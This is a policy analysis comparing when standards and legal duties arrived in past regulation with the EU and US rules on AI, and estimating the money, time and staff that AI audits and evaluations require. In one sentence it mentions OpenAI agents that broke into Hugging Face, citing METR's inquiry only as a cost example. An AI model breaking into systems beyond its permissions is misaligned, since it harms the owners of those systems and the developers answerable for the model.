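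For most states, the standard came before the legal duty. But the standard might have taken much longer if Massachusetts had waited for it before passing a law. That law, and the fear that other states would pass conflicting ones, gave manufacturers a commercial reason to agree on a standard. OpenAI gave a similar reason for supporting the Illinois law.

ISO/IEC 42001 shows the risk of writing a standard with no particular law in mind, since European regulators found that it did not fit theirs. Early adopters still have less left to do, because the draft of EN 18286 includes a guide for companies already using the international standard.

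### How far these cases apply to AI

| Case | When the duty began | When the written standard came |
|---|---|---|
| American company audits | 1933 and 1934 | First formal statement in 1939 |
| Boilers in Massachusetts | 1907 | 1907, written by the state |
| Boilers in states that adopted the national code | After 1915 | 1915 |
| General-purpose models in the EU | August 2025 | Code of practice in July 2025; no harmonised standard |
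| High-risk AI in the EU | December 2027, moved from August 2026 | One harmonised standard by October 2026 |

Good standards have appeared both before and after legal duties, so neither order is a general rule. In these cases, the people who could write a standard finished it when they had a strong reason to, such as a scandal, the threat of conflicting laws or a deadline that was not postponed. A legal duty can supply that reason, but it did not for the EU's high-risk standards, whose drafters had little to lose from being late.

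Five rows are far too few to settle whether standards come before legal duties or after them, and they are not a fair sample. People remember the boiler code because it succeeded. It is much harder to find standards that committees abandoned, or duties that legislators quietly dropped for lack of a standard.

The older cases also involved easier problems. Anyone could see that a boiler had exploded, and an auditor who visited a warehouse could see whether it was empty. Steel behaved the same way from year to year, so engineers could improve their code gradually. An AI standard that took four years to write, as the boiler code did, would have to cover models that did not exist when the committee first met. If Larkfield's danger threshold is too high, there may be no visible sign until somebody has used the model to do serious harm.

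The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of connected products, is a closer comparison. It also relies on standards from CEN and CENELEC, along with a third body. In July 2026 the Commission drafted an amendment that would give these bodies two more months for the standards due that year, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *The Commission's Draft Amendment Pushes the CRA's 2026 Harmonised-Standard Deadlines Back* (2026). Companies' deadlines would not change. The first standard came out on November 18, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. That was 21 months after the Commission's request, compared with 38 months for the first AI standard.

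Security engineers had more existing standards to build on, so the fixed date may not explain the difference. The main duties under the Cyber Resilience Act begin on December 11, 2027, nine days after those for Larkfield's hiring tool. By then it should be clear which set of standards was ready.

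## What testing and auditing cost in money, time and staff

European rules will require companies that sell hiring software to complete conformity assessments from December 2027, and an Illinois audit requirement takes effect a month later. Published costs for such assessments and audits range from under $2,000 to several hundred thousand dollars. Many of these figures come from people who sell this work, buy it or want a bigger budget to do it, and few cover the same items.

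### What one check costs

Bias audits of hiring tools are the cheapest. Bias Audit USA charges $1,950 for one tool and $3,950 for two or three, according to *How much does a NYC bias audit cost?* (Langley, 2026), which is partly an advertisement because Langley works for the firm. Langley writes that complex audits at large firms commonly cost in the low to mid five figures and that most auditors don't publish prices. Pandologic, which sells recruitment software, estimated that an audit by the firm it used could cost $20,000 to $75,000, according to *AI Bias Audits Are Coming*, published by SHRM, an association of human resources staff.

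Pandologic paid for a broader audit than New York requires. Its auditors examined several ways customers used the software, including how advertising a job in extra postcodes affected the diversity of applicants. An auditor who only has to divide one selection rate by another can reasonably charge much less if the records are complete, but $1,950 won't pay for much investigation if half the applicants' data is missing.

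Two days of violations could cost a New York employer $2,000 in fines, more than the cheapest audit, so price doesn't explain why so few employers there posted one.

Fees for the yearly audits under the EU's Digital Services Act are harder to find. Before the law passed, the European Commission estimated €55,000 to €545,000 a year for each very large platform, but nobody had yet done such an audit, and the Commission was promoting the law. News reports usually give the fees that the Commission charges the largest platforms for its own supervision, which came to €58.2 million according to Kroet (2025), *EU Commission gathered €58m in fees for supervising digital platforms*. The platforms pay their auditors separately.

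The European Commission's 2021 estimates for the AI Act assumed that a typical high-risk system cost €170,000. Meeting the requirements would add €6,000 to €7,000, and checking that the system met them would add another €3,000 to €7,500. These figures leave out most of the cost for a company with no quality management system. A study for the Commission estimated that setting one up would cost €193,000 to €330,000, more than the typical AI system.

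The best figure for a large investigation of frontier models comes from METR's inquiry into the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free. A pre-release test could cost much more or less than this investigation of an incident. The estimate excludes staff, but computing probably cost several times as much as they did. METR had three people at OpenAI's premises for six days. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, puts the full cost of a technical employee in government at about $350,000 a year. At that rate, the visits cost around $25,000 in staff time, and another month of analysis and writing by all three people would have added less than $90,000.

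Wages are most of the cost of older kinds of audit, but computing is a major cost of testing AI. Testing may therefore become cheaper as computing prices fall, or more expensive as testers give models longer tasks.

### The same bill for different companies

A $400,000 evaluation would take 0.08% of the revenue of a company with $500 million a year, the threshold in the state laws on frontier developers, and 8% of the revenue of a company with $5 million. The smaller company might have to give up a new product or a couple of engineers to pay for it. Illinois exempts the smaller company from audits, which removes the cost but leaves a small company with a dangerous model unaudited.

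Revenue is also an imperfect guide to what a developer can afford. A company that earns $600 million and spends $2 billion on computing may be short of cash, though a $400,000 expense would still be a tiny part of its spending.

Vendors of ordinary software can spread the cost of an audit across their customers. If Larkfield pays $20,000 to audit its hiring tool and 20 employers rely on the result, the audit costs $1,000 per employer. But pooling the employers' data can conceal a badly chosen cut-off at one of them. Auditing each employer's records separately would give applicants more information but cost more in total.

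Differences between laws can cost more than the checks do. In a draft assessment for the Digital Services Act, the European Commission estimated that common rules would save a medium-sized company around €400,000 a year, and a company operating in more than ten member states as much as €4 million to €11 million. The Commission wanted common rules, so it had a reason to favour high estimates, but the figures help explain why developers that accept audits in Illinois still ask for one national law.

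### What governments spend

The British AI Security Institute reports funding of £66 million a year and has more than 100 technical staff. The money pays for research as well as tests, and the institute also has priority access to national computing facilities.

Congress gave CAISI up to $10 million for 2026. IFP puts the total at about $15 million because it includes a year's share of a loan from a government technology fund. At $400,000 each, 25 investigations like METR's would use up the $10 million. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, so most of them must have cost far less.

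Representative Jay Obernolte called his own bill's $20 million a year for CAISI "insufficient", according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He offered an amendment to raise the amount to $100 million but withdrew it, saying it was "not possible right now to know exactly how much money is required". His draft Great American AI Act had used the same $100 million figure for 2027 to 2029, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*. IFP interviewed evaluation organisations and based its estimates on the costs of staff, computing and contracts. It wants a larger CAISI, but it published its assumptions.

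| Proposal or estimate for CAISI | Amount a year | What it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Obernolte's bill on CAISI | $20 million | The agency, from 2027 to 2032 |
| IFP's lower estimate | $26 million | Basic evaluations and baseline standards |
| White House request for 2027 | $27 million | The agency, with faster tests of frontier models |
| IFP's higher estimate | $84 million | Everything the administration's AI plan asks of CAISI |
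| Great American AI Act draft | $100 million | The agency, including licences for auditors |

The bills would authorise spending, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), which would fund the department that houses CAISI, was still a draft on November 12, six weeks into the financial year.

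IFP also calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year on AI evaluation if it devoted the same share of its government budget to it as Britain does. That figure is a poor guide to how much money the work needs, because a test of whether a model helps with biological weapons costs about the same to write in a large country as in a small one.

Congress gave NIST, CAISI's parent agency, $55 million for AI research and measurement science, including $10 million for CAISI, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which members of Congress asked for full funding for NIST's work. A legislator who wants standards first could therefore fund NIST's other laboratories without expanding CAISI.

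Licensing auditors would also cost money, but there are fewer estimates of how much. The California Senate Rules Committee listed only "unknown, potentially significant" costs to the state's justice department for the January 2026 version of SB 813.

### Four models in seven weeks

On November 18, 2026, Google DeepMind released its fourth model in seven weeks, according to the testing company Artificial Analysis. The average gap between releases was about 16 days.

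The White House framework allows officials up to 30 days with a model before trusted partners receive it. If Google had submitted all four models, officials would have had about two under review at any time. They could have avoided delaying any release if they had enough staff to review models in parallel and received each one a month early. A single team spending 30 days on each model would have needed 120 days, and the fourth model would have come out about six weeks late. The effect of a 30-day rule therefore depends heavily on how many testers the government has.

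| Check | What it could have covered | When the findings would arrive |
|---|---|---|
| 30-day federal review | The cyber abilities of each version submitted | Before release |
| Report by a licensed auditor every six months | Safeguards and records for all four models | Up to about six months after a release |
| Yearly compliance audit | Whether Google ran the tests it had promised for all four | Up to a year or more after a release |
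| Product certification that takes 6 to 12 months | One version | After its successors were on sale |

The findings of a yearly audit go out of date less quickly than test scores do, so the audit's slow pace is less of a problem than it looks. A test score from October is of little use in judging a model released in November. But if an auditor learned that Google had skipped a promised test for one of the four models, that would still matter a year later, because the same managers would probably be releasing the next model.

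Officials could save time by reviewing only models that are more capable than any they have already tested. Europe's code of practice similarly waives outside evaluation for a model at least as safe as one that has been through the process. But someone still has to establish that the two models are alike, and that decision should not be left to a developer in a hurry.

A delay may cost the developer more than the test. If a company has $500 million in yearly revenue and its new model would raise that by 5%, each month of delay costs it about $2.1 million in sales, roughly five times the price of a $400,000 evaluation. The company can avoid this loss by submitting the model early enough, so a predictable review is much cheaper than one that officials can start or extend without warning.

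### Who would do the work

No one has reliably counted the organisations that can audit a frontier developer. Illinois keeps no list, and California has not yet designated anyone. The UK government counted more than 524 companies in Britain's AI assurance market, with an estimated 12,500 employees, but outside assessors are a fairly small part of that market. Few of those employees could judge whether a model would help someone make a pathogen.

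The shortage is much worse for some kinds of work than others. Auditors of hiring tools need statistics and some employment law, and the $1,950 price suggests that people with both are not very scarce. The market is still concentrated, with three firms producing more than half of the published New York audits, according to Bias Audit USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*, which relies on an academic study.

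Large accounting firms can also staff compliance audits when a law requires them. *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, published in Compact by writers at KPMG, reports that the second round of European audits covered 23 platforms and search engines. The firms could use staff who already knew how to check a company's records and controls.

Tests of dangerous abilities and reviews of whether a safety framework is adequate would be harder to staff. The shortage is more manageable than it sounds because few people are needed. METR has six employees working inside Anthropic. The same arrangement at all six companies that signed the White House accord would take 36 people, equal to about a third of AISI's technical staff. At IFP's rate, they would cost $12.6 million a year. The companies could easily afford that, but CAISI could not on its present budget.

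Higher salaries alone may not attract enough qualified staff. British assurance firms told the government that they struggle to attract and keep people with the right skills, and that they mostly train auditors themselves because useful courses are scarce. IFP assumes a salary of $195,200 for technical staff at CAISI and accepts that senior researchers would need more. Leadership turnover at the agency might also give specialists with offers from developers reason to hesitate. ABC News reports that officials hired a director in April and fired him within days, and that his replacement resigned after a few months.

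An audit mandate and a standards programme would compete for some of the same specialists. A standards body would want the biologist who can judge Larkfield's danger threshold to write a method for setting one. If Illinois developers hire every such specialist in 2028, the method may be delayed. Compliance auditors would mostly come from accounting and law, so requiring their work early would draw few people away from writing standards.

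IFP suggests easing the competition by having CAISI put most of its early technical effort into building tests, then move staff to running them. It expects many tests to last for years without major updates. That looks too optimistic, and test builders will probably have to keep building new ones, because METR's hardest software tasks were already too easy for Claude Mythos 5 by June.

Working on audits can train people who later write standards, but firms will only invest in training if they expect the work to continue. ArentFox Schiff notes that the audit rules in the Great American AI Act draft would have expired three years after enactment unless Congress renewed them. Developers would have had a year to comply, so audit firms would have had about two years to recover what they spent on new staff.

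### What mistakes cost

Fees and budgets are the easiest costs to count. Wrong results, needless delays and long waits for standards could cause much larger losses, but nobody has measured those losses for frontier models.

In Gujarat, researchers could measure how often auditors falsely passed a pollution reading. No such figure exists for tests of dangerous AI abilities, but we can calculate how much a test would need to reduce risk to justify its cost. A $400,000 evaluation would pay for itself if it cut the chance of a $1 billion disaster by 1 in 2,500. If it also delayed the company in the earlier example by a month, at a cost of $2.1 million, it would have to cut the chance by about 1 in 400. Many people would guess that a good test does better than that.

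Delaying a model's release can harm people as well as reduce the developer's sales. If a hospital gets a better diagnostic model a month late, some patients may receive worse care without ever knowing it. Nobody has published an estimate of the harm caused by AI review delays. Regulators could start by recording when a developer considered each model ready, submitted it, and released it. Those dates would at least show how much of the delay came from the review.

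**Harm while standards are written.** The EU postponed its rules for hiring software by 16 months, and nobody has measured how much the delay will harm applicants. The invented figures for Larkfield give an idea of the scale. Its tool passed 180 of 800 women in a year, and would have passed 240 at the men's rate. If the tool was at fault, 60 women a year missed an interview, or 80 over the 16 months. A $1,950 audit that led Larkfield to close the gap would cost about $33 for each interview gained in the first year, plus whatever Larkfield spent on fixing the tool. But New York's law would let an employer publish the ratio and change nothing, in which case the audit would gain no interviews.
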